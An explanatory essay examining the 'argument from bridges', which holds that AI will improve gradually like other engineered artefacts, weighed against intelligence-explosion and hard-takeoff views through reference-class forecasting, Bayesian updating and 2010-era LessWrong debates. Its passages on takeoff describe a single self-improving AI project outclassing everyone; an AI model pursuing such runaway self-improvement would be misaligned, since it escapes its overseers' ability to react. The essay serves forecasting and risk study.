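# The argument from bridges: whether AI should be expected to improve like other engineered things

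## What the argument from bridges claims

The argument from bridges is an inference about how far and how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve. People design and build AI systems, as they do bridges, aircraft and engines. Those other technologies got better over many decades, became more and more expensive to improve, ran into limits and never escaped their makers' control. On this view, AI will do much the same, and anyone who expects otherwise has to explain why, if engineering can lead to runaway growth in scale, there are no enormous bridges.

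The argument from bridges challenges people who expect AI to take over the work of improving AI and then reach abilities far beyond any human's. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) points out that if AI can grow that way, and quickly by human standards, plans that rely on people noticing trouble and reacting to it will probably fail. If AI improves as bridges did, people will have time to react.

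Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is an engineered artefact.
2. Engineered artefacts have improved gradually, at rising cost and towards limits.
3. Forecasters should expect a new member of a class to behave like the rest, unless they have good reason to expect otherwise.
4. So AI will improve gradually, at rising cost and towards limits.

The argument sets a default expectation and does not prove its conclusion. Because premise 3 contains an "unless", someone can accept that AI is engineered, accept everything about the history of engineering, and still reject the conclusion by giving a reason why AI is different. Most of the disagreement is about such reasons. The physicist David Deutsch, quoted in the online collection *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, saw "no reason to single out AI as a mould-breaking technology". He based this on the billions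 of human minds that already exist, not on bridges, but he too refused to make an exception for AI without a reason. The reply in the same collection offers some possible reasons: digital minds would be fast, easy to copy and better at coordinating their goals.

### The forecasting rule

Premise 3 comes from the psychology of prediction. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, as Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The guesses clustered around two years. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same point. About 40 per cent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years, as far as the expert could recall. Kahneman's team took eight.

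When the team members counted the chapters they had written and those still to come, they were taking the inside view, which means forecasting from a model of how the particular case works. In the second answer, the expert took the outside view, forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases without modelling the details of this one. The other curriculum teams were the reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the new one to base a forecast on. The 40 per cent is a base rate, the share of a reference class in which a given outcome occurred.

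Kahneman treats the outside view as a baseline prediction, the one you would make if you knew only the category a thing belongs to, and he expects people to adjust it. Asked to guess the height of a woman in New York, you start from the average for the city. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you guess higher. Premise 3 likewise sets a baseline and allows departures from it for good reason. So the dispute over AI is partly about whether its special features are good evidence for an adjustment, like the son's place on the team, or are more like the hopes of a textbook team that felt it was doing well. People have a bad record of telling these apart. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency among decision makers to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. Defenders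 of the argument are therefore wary of claimed exceptions, which seems fair to me, though this tendency cannot show that any particular exception is false.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), the forecaster chooses a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for real comparison, then establishes how outcomes were distributed across that class, and then places the new project within the distribution. Flyvbjerg reports that forecasts of bridge and tunnel costs had been wrong by 33.8 per cent on average, a number that anyone planning another bridge can use directly. The argument from bridges depends on a much more distant comparison, between bridges and AI. Its slogan form also omits the second step, since it cites one familiar kind of artefact without any count of how many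 others levelled off, jumped or kept climbing. Flyvbjerg adds two cautions that apply to AI. The outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and a good class is harder to find for a new and unfamiliar technology.

*Inside Outside View* notes that "outside view" has also picked up looser meanings. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk against the fear of runaway AI, it means judging an idea by the look of the people who hold it. For example, if visitors in robes and beads present an airtight case that a UFO is coming, their clothing is still evidence against it. This may be sensible advice for dealing with cults, but it doesn't involve a base rate, which the argument from bridges needs.

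### Three claims in one

Premise 2 packs together three observations about artefacts, and each supports a different forecast about AI.

The **ceiling claim** is that AI capability will level off at a modest height, because artefacts meet limits. Nearly everyone agrees that some limit exists, so anyone defending the claim has to show that the limit is near. The Idle Words talk, though sceptical, grants that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. A cheetah might once have seemed as fast as anything could go, but then people built motorcycles. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and nobody knows how to find out by reasoning alone.

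The **pace claim** rests on the idea that AI will improve gradually, without sudden jumps ahead of trend. Such a jump is called a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a measure had been rising by one point a year and then rose by ten points overnight, the discontinuity would be ten years.

The growing effort needed for each improvement leads to the **feedback claim**, that AI will not speed up its own improvement enough to run away. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, introduces it with a parable about a small manufacturer. The owner hires engineers to find better methods, sells more, spends the extra profit on more research, and pulls further ahead of the competition each time. Gains feed further gains in that business, but *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* holds that each further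 improvement to AI will probably take more effort as AI becomes more capable, so AI can help improve itself without the process running away.

These claims can come apart. Take wheels on suitcases, which *Foom & Doom 1* lists among the few sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier and didn't. The improvement arrived in one step, and then there was not much further to go. A technology like that breaks the pace claim and fits the ceiling claim. (The post argues for a sudden takeoff of AI, and concedes that such breakthroughs are rare where the possible profits are extreme.)

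Computer chips, by contrast, have improved enormously, and did so steadily and predictably. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* describes Moore's Law as the observation that the number of transistors available for the same price doubled about every two years. Fifty years at that rate is 25 doublings, a factor of about 33 million, so the ceiling would be high even if progress stopped tomorrow.

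Yudkowsky illustrates feedback with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. He offers it as a simple process to think with and says explicitly that he is not arguing by analogy. The key quantity is *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. As the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in six-inch steps, the neutron level rose after each step and then settled. After one more pull, *k* reached 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Neutrons had been producing new neutrons all along, but each generation more than replaced itself only after that last pull. The feedback claim is therefore only that the loop of AI improving AI is not strong enough to sustain itself and accelerate, which is compatible with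 AI doing a great deal to improve AI.

The ceiling claim does imply the feedback claim, since a low enough ceiling would leave no room for a runaway. The reverse does not hold, because AI could climb as chips did without ever jumping or running away. Yudkowsky describes a future of this kind, which he calls "intelligence combustion." AI takes on a growing share of the world's mental work, and economic growth speeds up gradually until the economy is doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. The pace claim would be true in that future, even though the world would look nothing like the history of bridges.

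### The explosion that the argument denies

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the opposing view in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

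An intelligence explosion is runaway growth in AI capability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. Good's reasoning addresses the "unless" in premise 3. A longer bridge doesn't make the engineer who designs the next one more intelligent, but a better AI system might be a better AI engineer. This difference is real, and it is the strongest candidate for a good reason to depart from the baseline, but it does not justify Good's "unquestionably". A machine that designs a slightly better successor starts an explosion only if later successors keep improving enough, and Good's passage gives no grounds for thinking they would.

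Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow by its length. In Yudkowsky's account of a "hard takeoff", a single AI project improves itself until it outclasses everyone else, which could take anywhere from seconds to years. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a "sharp localized takeoff", in which a far more powerful kind of AI that needs much less computing power for what it does suddenly appears in an unprepared world. Both accounts contradict the pace claim as well as the ceiling claim. A slow takeoff contradicts the ceiling claim but not necessarily the pace claim.

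### What "scale" means

The scale of a bridge can mean its span (the distance between supports), the load it carries, or its cost. The scale of an AI system usually means its computing power and data, and sometimes its measured ability. *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie, 2026) illustrates the growth in computing power. In 2012 AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the present boom, ran on two graphics chips in a bedroom. The computing power used to train leading systems has since grown four- to fivefold a year. Meta is building a data centre in Louisiana whose footprint would cover much of Manhattan's width and stretch from the island's lower end to north of Central Park.

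It is tempting to call that data centre the big bridge. But span is something people want from a bridge, and computing power is something they spend on an AI system. Its proper counterpart is steel, or money. The counterpart of span is what the system can do, and the link between the two is loose. Researchers describe it with a scaling law, a fitted curve relating a system's performance to its size or to the resources that went into it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, explain that a system's prediction error on material it has not seen falls as a power of computing power:

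error = *a* × (computing power)^(−*k*)

Here *a* and *k* are constants, and this *k* is unrelated to the reactor's *k*. Early measurements put it between 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the task. Halving the error takes about seven times the computing power when *k* is 0.35 and about 20,000 times when it is 0.07. An enormous increase in scale, in the sense of resources, can therefore produce only a modest improvement, so photographs of building sites are weak evidence for or against the ceiling claim.

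Ability is also harder to measure than span because it has no agreed unit like the metre. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish the falling error curve from the bolder idea that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls, and they argue that good measures of such abilities are lacking. They cite work in which the arithmetic skill of OpenAI's GPT models seemed to appear suddenly when researchers counted only fully correct answers, but the jump disappeared when the researchers scored how close each answer came. Anyone testing the pace claim has to specify which measure is supposed to change smoothly.

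### Where the argument can fail

Premise 3 needs checking first, because without it no fact about bridges is relevant to AI. Whether it holds depends on when past cases have been a reliable guide to new ones, and on how accurate earlier forecasts of AI from base rates have been.

Premise 1 is true, but AI belongs to many classes besides engineered artefacts. It may belong more naturally with electricity, industry and farming, which changed how other work gets done, or it may fit no class well. Yudkowsky complains of "reference class tennis", in which each side offers its favourite comparison and neither has to accept the other's.

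Premise 2 concerns history and physics, including how bridges grew, what limits their length, whether other technologies levelled off, and how often they jumped ahead of their trend. These records are relevant to the ceiling and pace claims, but much less so to the feedback claim, because bridges don't do engineering. Evidence on that claim has to come from AI that helps to build better AI.

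## When past cases are a sound guide to a new one

Forecasting from similar cases has a good record of predicting the cost of large construction projects, including bridges. Researchers have a fair idea of why it works there, which matters because the argument from bridges relies on the same method to predict something different, how capable a technology will become.

### Correcting a budget

Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky laid the foundations in 1979. They found that errors of judgement tend to lean one way instead of scattering at random. Flyvbjerg describes their remedy as moving the best guess towards the average of the reference class and widening the range of plausible outcomes. As a formula, moving the guess looks roughly like this:

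corrected forecast = class average + *r* × (own forecast − class average)

Here *r* measures how well forecasts of this kind have distinguished cases that went better than average from those that went worse. It is 0 if they were useless and 1 if they were perfect. For Kahneman's curriculum team, we can take the class average as 102 months, the middle of the expert's range, and the team's own forecast as 24. If *r* is 0.2, the corrected forecast is 102 + 0.2 × (24 − 102), or about 86 months, a little over seven years. The team had no good case for a higher *r*, since the curriculum expert, when asked to compare it with the others, thought it slightly below average in resources and potential. The members continued the project, and schools rarely used what they produced.

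In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi worked out corrections to cost estimates for the British Department for Transport, using records rather than an expert's memory. They grouped together kinds of project with similar risks of overrun, such as bridges and tunnels. For each class, they looked at how far completed projects had exceeded their budgets. Among 172 roads, for example, 40 per cent had overrun by no more than 10 per cent, and 80 per cent by no more than 32 per cent. Planners of a new project decide how much risk of an overrun they will accept, then use the distribution for its class to find the percentage to add to their estimate.

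| Type of project | Average overrun | Addition for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Addition for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |

Suppose engineers estimate that a new bridge will cost £200 million. A government with dozens of projects can let savings on some offset overruns on others, so it might accept an even chance of going over budget. It would then add 23 per cent and set aside £246 million. A town building only this bridge would want better odds. For an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget, it would add 55 per cent and set aside £310 million. The engineers based their estimate on the river and the design, but the percentages added to it come entirely from other bridge and tunnel projects.

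The first recorded use was on a tram line in Edinburgh, also in 2004. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 per cent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers applied the additions for rail and got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 per cent chance. Judged by earlier projects, the promoters' allowance was too small.

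### What makes a class informative

Flyvbjerg also asked why the forecasts were so bad. Poor data or crude models should produce errors in both directions, and the errors should shrink as methods improve. Seventy years of cost records showed neither pattern. Flyvbjerg attributes the overruns to honest optimism and to strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs to get projects approved. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) gives the Sydney Opera House as an example of strategic misrepresentation. Politicians published a budget of 7 million Australian dollars to win approval before an election, and the building cost 102 million. People planning the next big project will face similar temptations, so past overruns are good evidence about future ones.

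This suggests that the method should be used only when one process produced all the outcomes in the class and is still at work in the new case. Muehlhauser (2013) describes this condition as a similar causal structure in *Model Combination and Adjustment*. Yudkowsky's post *The Outside View's Domain* illustrates how the method fails without it, using a parable adapted from an argument by Plato. In the argument, sleeping and waking are opposites and each comes out of the other, so the living must come from the dead, because life and death are opposites too. The inference fails because the process that wakes a sleeper does not revive the dead.

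There are three more conditions. The class needs enough cases to show how outcomes vary, though a rough record will do when the pattern is clear enough. The curriculum expert was working from memory, but the gap between two years and seven was so wide that better records would hardly have changed the advice. The new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. And someone must be able to measure the outcome the same way each time, as they can with the cost of a bridge.

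The argument from bridges can draw on thousands of artefacts as past cases, but even a proper count of them would settle less than it seems to. Suppose someone lists 60 technologies and finds that none of them ran away. If the true rate of runaways were 5 per cent, a list of 60 would still contain none nearly one time in twenty (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). Finding none therefore shows that runaways are uncommon, but not that they are as rare as one in a thousand.

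Similarity is a bigger problem. Bridges, aircraft and engines differ from one another in almost every respect, but none of them can do engineering. AI differs from all of them in that respect, which is the one that matters most for the feedback claim. The difference may matter less for the ceiling and pace claims.

It is also hard to name one process behind the improvement of all artefacts. One technology may be limited by the strength of a material and another by fuel or the size of the market, and none of these limits automatically applies to AI. A better candidate is that researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. This plausibly holds in most of engineering, including AI, as long as people do most of the research. It gives the pace claim some support, because large jumps should be rare if each advance takes many people a lot of effort.

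The pace claim is also the easiest to measure. Once someone has chosen a measure, such as speed or cost, they can look for and count jumps of ten years' progress. It is harder to tell whether a technology has levelled off, because one that seems finished may improve again after a pause. It is harder still for AI, because there is no agreed unit for its ability.

### A bridge's cost and a new thing's powers

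When people budget for a bridge, they know what it will do but are uncertain how much it will cost and how long it will take. According to Flyvbjerg, the outside view has its greatest advantage in projects that use well-known technology but are new to the people running them, and most projects are like that. Past projects of this kind might help forecast the cost of an AI data centre, but not the abilities of the AI that runs inside it. Even on cost, Flyvbjerg's figures are less detailed for projects closer to AI. For IT systems, he could offer only a range of additions to the budget, from 10 to 200 per cent, with no distribution behind it.

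A study of 44 pioneer chemical plants by the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, is an intermediate case. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors report that the plants cost, on average, more than twice the initial estimates. A year after starting up, about half were producing less than 75 per cent of what their designers had intended, and a quarter of them less than 50 per cent. These plants are a real reference class for novel technology, with measured performance. They give forecasters reason to discount what the builders of a first-of-its-kind system promise, probably including developers of AI. But the study measured shortfalls against a plan. A plant that runs at half its intended capacity shows that its designers were overconfident. The ceiling claim needs evidence about how good chemical plants can eventually get, which the study doesn't provide.

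### How strict to be

Few interesting questions meet all these conditions, so forecasters disagree about what to do when a class meets only some of them. The economist Robin Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued the point with Yudkowsky on a mailing list. Yudkowsky held that an outside view needs cases that are close to repeated draws from one urn, and that there are none for the arrival of AI. Hanson proposed a class anyway. He suggested collecting the occasions on which someone predicted an event and called it unlike anything before, then counting how often the event happened and how long it took. Yudkowsky objected that someone who makes up a class with an answer already in mind will choose cases that fit it.

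Hanson replied that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He pointed out that simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition, even though the world is not linear. This is reasonable as a point about experts, but it doesn't carry over to AI as easily as he implies. Researchers can show that a formula beats an expert because they have outcomes to score both against. Nobody has yet scored a made-up reference class for AI this way, and Hanson proposed the count in his message but did not carry it out.

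Hanson's later defence is more modest and, for that reason, harder to answer. In *Parsing The Parable*, a reply to Yudkowsky's story about Plato, he called the outside and inside views roughly equal in value and denied that his outside view of AI overrides every inside view. He granted that uncertainty makes it harder to choose a class of past cases, but said it also makes it harder to model the case itself, since the modeller has to pick a few factors and guess at their values. So a person who rejects the record of bridges because AI is too new has the same reason to doubt a detailed theory of how AI will develop. Hanson expected people to keep offering reasons why AI is an exception, as investors did for internet companies in the dotcom boom. In a line quoted in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he advised keeping "an open mind, but a wary open mind".

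We should be wary of reference classes as well. *Multitudinous outside views*, a later forum post, criticizes people who use a class that works badly because they can't find a better one. A poor class can still provide a starting estimate, but further evidence should move that estimate easily.

Muehlhauser recommends using several reference classes at once and weighting each by its relevance. Someone choosing a restaurant in a strange city might consult online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food, and pick a Thai place that does well on all three. If they then ate a miracle fruit, which makes sour things taste sweet for about an hour, they would adjust their forecast for dinner using what they know about how the fruit works, since none of those sources took it into account. Muehlhauser also prefers "an outside view" to "the outside view", because "the" hides the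 fact that somebody chose the class. On this approach, bridges would be one class among several for AI, and the case for each of the others would have to be made separately.

Muehlhauser's example of an inside view beating an outside one comes from computing. For decades, chips had become faster at doing one operation after another, through several changes in the underlying hardware, and someone taking the outside view would have expected that to continue. Physical reasoning about power and heat suggested the trend would break down around 2005, and it did so in 2004. This is an odd precedent for the argument from bridges, because knowledge of the details pointed to a limit when the past record pointed to more growth.

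The example is also less clear-cut than it looks. In comments on Muehlhauser's post, a researcher who had gone through the industry's planning documents reported that engineers knew well in advance that current would leak through ever smaller transistors, and roughly when this would become critical. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress *would* stop, rather than warning that it might. The industry's targets for chip speed stayed far too optimistic until 2007. Engineers knew what would cause the trouble, but they could not tell from this whether somebody would find a way around it.

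### Adding evidence to a base rate

Probability theory has a rule for the adjusting. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose that 5 per cent of the technologies in some class jumped far ahead of their trend, and that a forecaster then gets evidence about a new member of the class.

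| Likelihood ratio | New odds of a jump | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1 to 95 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 3 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 10 | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| 19 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 to 19 | 84% |

A manufacturer's press release promising a revolution has a ratio near 1, because manufacturers promise revolutions whether or not one is coming. A prototype that easily beats every existing product might have a ratio of 10. With a base rate of 5 per cent, the forecaster should still bet against a jump, at roughly two to one, though strong enough evidence would make a jump more likely than not. Ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent, both given that the claim is true and given that it is false. Two tests of the same prototype, each with a ratio of 10, do not have a combined ratio of 100 if whatever inflated the first result would also inflate the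 second.

A base rate for all technologies doesn't help to assess the feedback claim, because AI can run away in the relevant sense only if it can do a good deal of the research that improves it. Suppose that one technology in a hundred can do that for itself, that half of those run away, and that none of the others do. The base rate is then 1 in 200. But once the forecaster learns that AI is one of the technologies that can do the research, the other 99 are no longer relevant and the probability becomes 1 in 2. If the forecaster had assumed that a tenth of the self-improving technologies run away, the base rate would have been 1 in 1,000 and the probability 1 in 10. In both cases the probability is just what the forecaster assumed for self-improving technologies, and including bridges and engines only lowers the base rate.

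### Beams, bridges and what goes into the prior

The rule assumes that the forecaster has already sorted the facts into a prior and some evidence. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate published in 2025, shows how much that sorting can matter. In it, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both worry about the dangers of advanced AI, argued over how soon it will arrive. By Benson-Tilsen's account, Demski had put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030 at 60 per cent. Benson-Tilsen thought that what the leading AI companies were doing had less than a 4 per cent chance of producing it by then. Those are odds of 3 to 2 and less than 1 to 24, which differ by a factor of more than 36. A gap that large could come from different priors, different readings of the evidence, or disagreement about which facts belong in the prior and which count as evidence.

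Benson-Tilsen argued that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms, and that a piece of silicon doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as "piles of steel aren't randomly bridges". On this view, before looking at any evidence, we should expect general intelligence to be rather a long way off. Benson-Tilsen also saw no strong evidence that researchers already have most of the ideas, and concluded that a forecast should spread its probability over many years.

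This use of bridges differs from the argument from bridges because it concerns how much people must know before a thing works at all. It is compatible with AI going far beyond human ability once people have that knowledge. An earlier post by Benson-Tilsen, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, makes the same comparison in reply to people who think AI could arrive any day because the known obstacles have gone. It argues that bridges don't hold weight merely because nothing prevents them. The post also reports an objection from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that things that grow often succeed unless something blocks them, and that breeders improved their animals with hardly any understanding of biology. Benson-Tilsen answers that breeders were choosing among animals that evolution had already refined, whereas AI researchers have nothing comparable to start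 from.

Demski accepted the point about silicon but noted that a bridge becomes much more likely where people are trying to build one. He denied that "a long way off" followed, and asked whether the same reasoning would show that bridges were a long way off. He later added that a prior that starts from raw matter gives a tiny probability to nearly everything people use today, so it has to take account of intelligent life, the industrial revolution and decades of computing before it can be used to predict anything about AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had people in mind all along, and that even someone who wants a bridge can't make one out of beams without understanding loads and steel. Demski thought this still depended on which people one pictures, since those who have gone to the trouble of collecting beams can usually build the bridge.

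Suppose, using invented numbers, that one heap of steel in a million becomes a bridge. Learning that a heap belongs to an experienced bridge contractor might multiply the odds by nine million, which gives 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. Another forecaster could reach the same figure by looking only at heaps that belong to bridge contractors and finding that 90 per cent of them become bridges. Both methods are right because each counts the contractor once. It would be a mistake to start at one in a million and then consider only the weather at the site, which leaves the contractor out, or to start at 90 per cent and raise the figure because a contractor is involved, which counts the same fact twice.

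Both mistakes are easy to make with AI. Someone who starts from engineered artefacts in general also has to count as evidence whatever sets AI apart from most of them, and people who use the slogan about bridges tend to skip that step. Someone who starts from a narrower class, chosen because its members transformed the economy, has already taken AI's power to transform the economy into account and can't count it again as a further reason to expect great things.

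When an AI system does something impressive, people rightly raise their estimate of its general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen argues that they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had supposed, which he calls a "missing update". The feat was then more likely without general intelligence than they had thought, so the likelihood ratio is closer to 1. Demski agreed with something like this, but he also concluded that AI advances incrementally and needs fewer rare, deep insights than he once expected. The two never settled how many of the necessary ideas researchers already had. Benson-Tilsen based his view of that on what AI could do in 2025, so it is the step in his argument that later results are most likely to change.

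## Choosing the class of things to which AI belongs

Any base rate for AI depends on which past cases a forecaster counts. AI is an engineered artefact, like a bridge, but it is also software, an ambitious invention and possibly a new kind of capable agent. These classes have very different histories. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem, which they debated long before computers existed.

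### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every individual thing has any number of properties, so it belongs to any number of classes. Venn imagined John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Smith should then stay at home if we class him as an Englishman, but move if we class him as a person with tuberculosis.

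It is natural to hope that the two figures together contain the answer, but they don't. Take 1,000 English residents of Madeira and 1,000 consumptive residents, with 50 people who belong to both groups. Here are two ways things might stand:

| Group | If Madeira helps all 50 | If Madeira harms all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| English, without consumption (950) | 900 harmed, 50 helped | 850 harmed, 100 helped |
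| Consumptive, not English (950) | 100 harmed, 850 helped | 50 harmed, 900 helped |
| All English residents (1,000) | 900 harmed | 900 harmed |
| All consumptive residents (1,000) | 900 helped | 900 helped |

The last two rows are the same in both columns. Someone with only those totals can't tell whether the move would help every person like Smith or none of them.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem remains even if we treat probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies. Suppose Smith's probability of recovery is how strongly a reasonable person would believe that he will recover. If nothing constrains that belief, it can't help Smith decide whether to travel. If the statistics constrain it, somebody still has to choose which statistics. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*,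 makes the same point about medicine, where a doctor who speaks of degrees of belief must still decide which facts should shape them.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and the two don't contradict each other. Hájek concedes that Smith still has to decide which to act on.

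The argument from bridges has a reasonable starting point. If we knew only that AI is an engineered artefact, we should expect it to improve gradually and at rising cost. But everyone in the debate knows much more about AI than that.

### The classes on offer

People have put AI into at least six classes. The table gives a rough reading of what each one implies for the three claims.

| Class | Ceiling claim | Pace claim | Feedback claim |
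|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered structures | For | For | Weakly for, since none of them does engineering |
| Software | Unclear, since most programs stick to one task | For, if updates are typical | Weakly for, since programs have long helped people write programs without a runaway |
| Ambitious technologies | Mixed | Mixed | Says little |
| Failed prophecies | For | For | For |
| New growth regimes | Against | Against, for the economy as a whole | Partly against, since growth fed further growth |
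| More capable species | Against | Against, by the standards of evolution | Says little, since no species redesigned its own brain |

Unlike the other rows, the row for failed prophecies concerns the people who make predictions, not how machines improve, even though it looks like the strongest support for the argument from bridges. The row for growth regimes comes from Hanson, who groups AI with farming and industry.

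Both sides use bridges as an example. An earlier version of AISafety.info's *Human level is not the limit*, an introductory article on the dangers of AI, lists skyscrapers much larger than us, bulldozers much stronger, airplanes much faster and "bridges that are much sturdier". From these examples it infers that machines can eventually become much better than people at solving problems in general. A later version drops the bridges but keeps the other three examples.

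One side compares a bridge with a human body and the other compares it with earlier bridges, and both comparisons rest on true facts. A bridge can carry loads that would crush any person and still be close to the maximum length its materials allow. So the article's comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human ability is a natural limit, but it doesn't settle how far above us the real limit is. The article's list is also selective, since it leaves out artificial hands, which engineers have worked on for a very long time without matching human hands.

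The rest of the article makes a better case, which doesn't depend on a reference class. It cites the speed of digital minds, how easily they can be copied, and their potential size, since a human head has to fit through the birth canal while a computer can fill a warehouse. These are reasons to think that the particular limits on human brains don't apply to machines.

### The dispute of 2010

LessWrong members argued in 2010 over which class AI belongs to. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a member with the username taw put superhuman AI in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, whether good or evil. taw wrote that this class is huge and has a success rate of 0 per cent. According to taw, readers could accept that such AI was very unlikely, name a class in which it was likely or, failing that, describe the situations in which the outside view goes badly wrong.

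Yudkowsky replied that taw's scepticism belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he said had never been correct either. He called the exchange "Reference Class Tennis" and told taw to make the next move. The commenter CronoDAS pointed out that for most of human history the future *was* much like the past. Another commenter, AngryParsley, observed that the same reasoning would have failed 50,000 years ago, when tens of millions of years without much change were about to end.

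taw's answer to AngryParsley was that a base rate yields chances, not certainties, and that a large class with no extreme events in it makes an extreme event improbable. That is right as far as it goes, but taw also admitted that past cases are almost never independent of one another. This matters a lot for prophecies. If a hundred sects copied their doomsday from the same scripture, their hundred failures are closer to one failure than to a hundred.

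Other commenters attacked the choice of class. Jonii changed it slightly, from the coming of a new world to enormous changes in society, and found plenty of successes. Another, michaelsullivan, argued that taw's method would rule out every new technology, because earlier attempts at something new either don't exist or have all failed. For example, powered aeroplanes also had a success rate of 0 per cent before the Wright brothers flew.

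CronoDAS asked whether we can judge perpetual motion machines by anything better than their record of success, which is 0 per cent, as it was for flying machines before the first one flew. Yudkowsky thought we plainly can, since even without hindsight people could tell a flying machine from a perpetual motion machine. CronoDAS agreed that birds had shown heavier-than-air flight to be possible. People could therefore distinguish the two classes by what they knew about physics and birds, even though the base rates were the same.

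Yudkowsky trusted the outside view in cases like Christmas shopping, where there are "a dozen examples" as similar to the new case as to each other. He thought forecasts 20 years ahead generally fail this test, because there are a hundred classes to choose from and picking one amounts to assuming the conclusion.

The commenter Larks gave examples of the outside view succeeding over long periods. People had repeatedly expected shortages of coal or food to halt economic growth, but it continued at 2 or 3 per cent a year. Political parties that seemed to have won power permanently later lost it. Yudkowsky accepted these as good examples but suspected that Larks had picked the cases that fit, and he asked what someone using the outside view would have predicted about nuclear weapons, the moon landing or the internet. Larks replied that none of those had changed the long-run trend. On this account,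 someone using the outside view can expect unprecedented inventions but should not expect them to change very much, although Larks named the industrial revolution as a better counterexample.

Larks's reply is the most useful part of the thread for judging the pace claim. An aeroplane is a big change if you count kinds of machine, but it barely shows up if you plot economic growth. So we can't give a base rate for "big changes" among past inventions until we specify what we are measuring.

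Roko also suggested in the thread that reference classes work, when they do, because grouping things by features we can see also groups them by hidden features, which determine what happens. A simple boundary around the class helps because it leaves little room to cheat. Roko's example was cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Cryonics looks more promising when grouped with medical treatments that rest on an accepted scientific theory than when grouped with everything that has promised a very long life, including the alchemists' elixirs. Each boundary directs attention to a different hidden feature, and the argument about cryonics is about which of those features matters.

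Yudkowsky expanded on his position in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. If he had to choose a reference class, he wrote, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the moment when human design began to supplement evolution. Judging by that class, anyone who predicts more of the same will look absurdly cautious. But he did not want to rely on it, because people will be able to find a suitable class afterwards whatever happens. They can compare AI to the origin of life if it improves explosively, to the invention of agriculture if the whole economy speeds up, or to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel if nothing happens.

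The post criticized Hanson for trying to close the discussion, and he objected that he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had. He described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, with outside views using concepts close to the surface that have proved useful in many settings, and inside views using deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted Yudkowsky to defend "intelligence" and "self-improving" as concepts of the deeper kind, and to look at how well other people had done when they relied on such concepts. Yudkowsky preferred to set the labels aside, list the events themselves and ask how much they imply about AI. He thought the invention of farming, described this way, implies very little.

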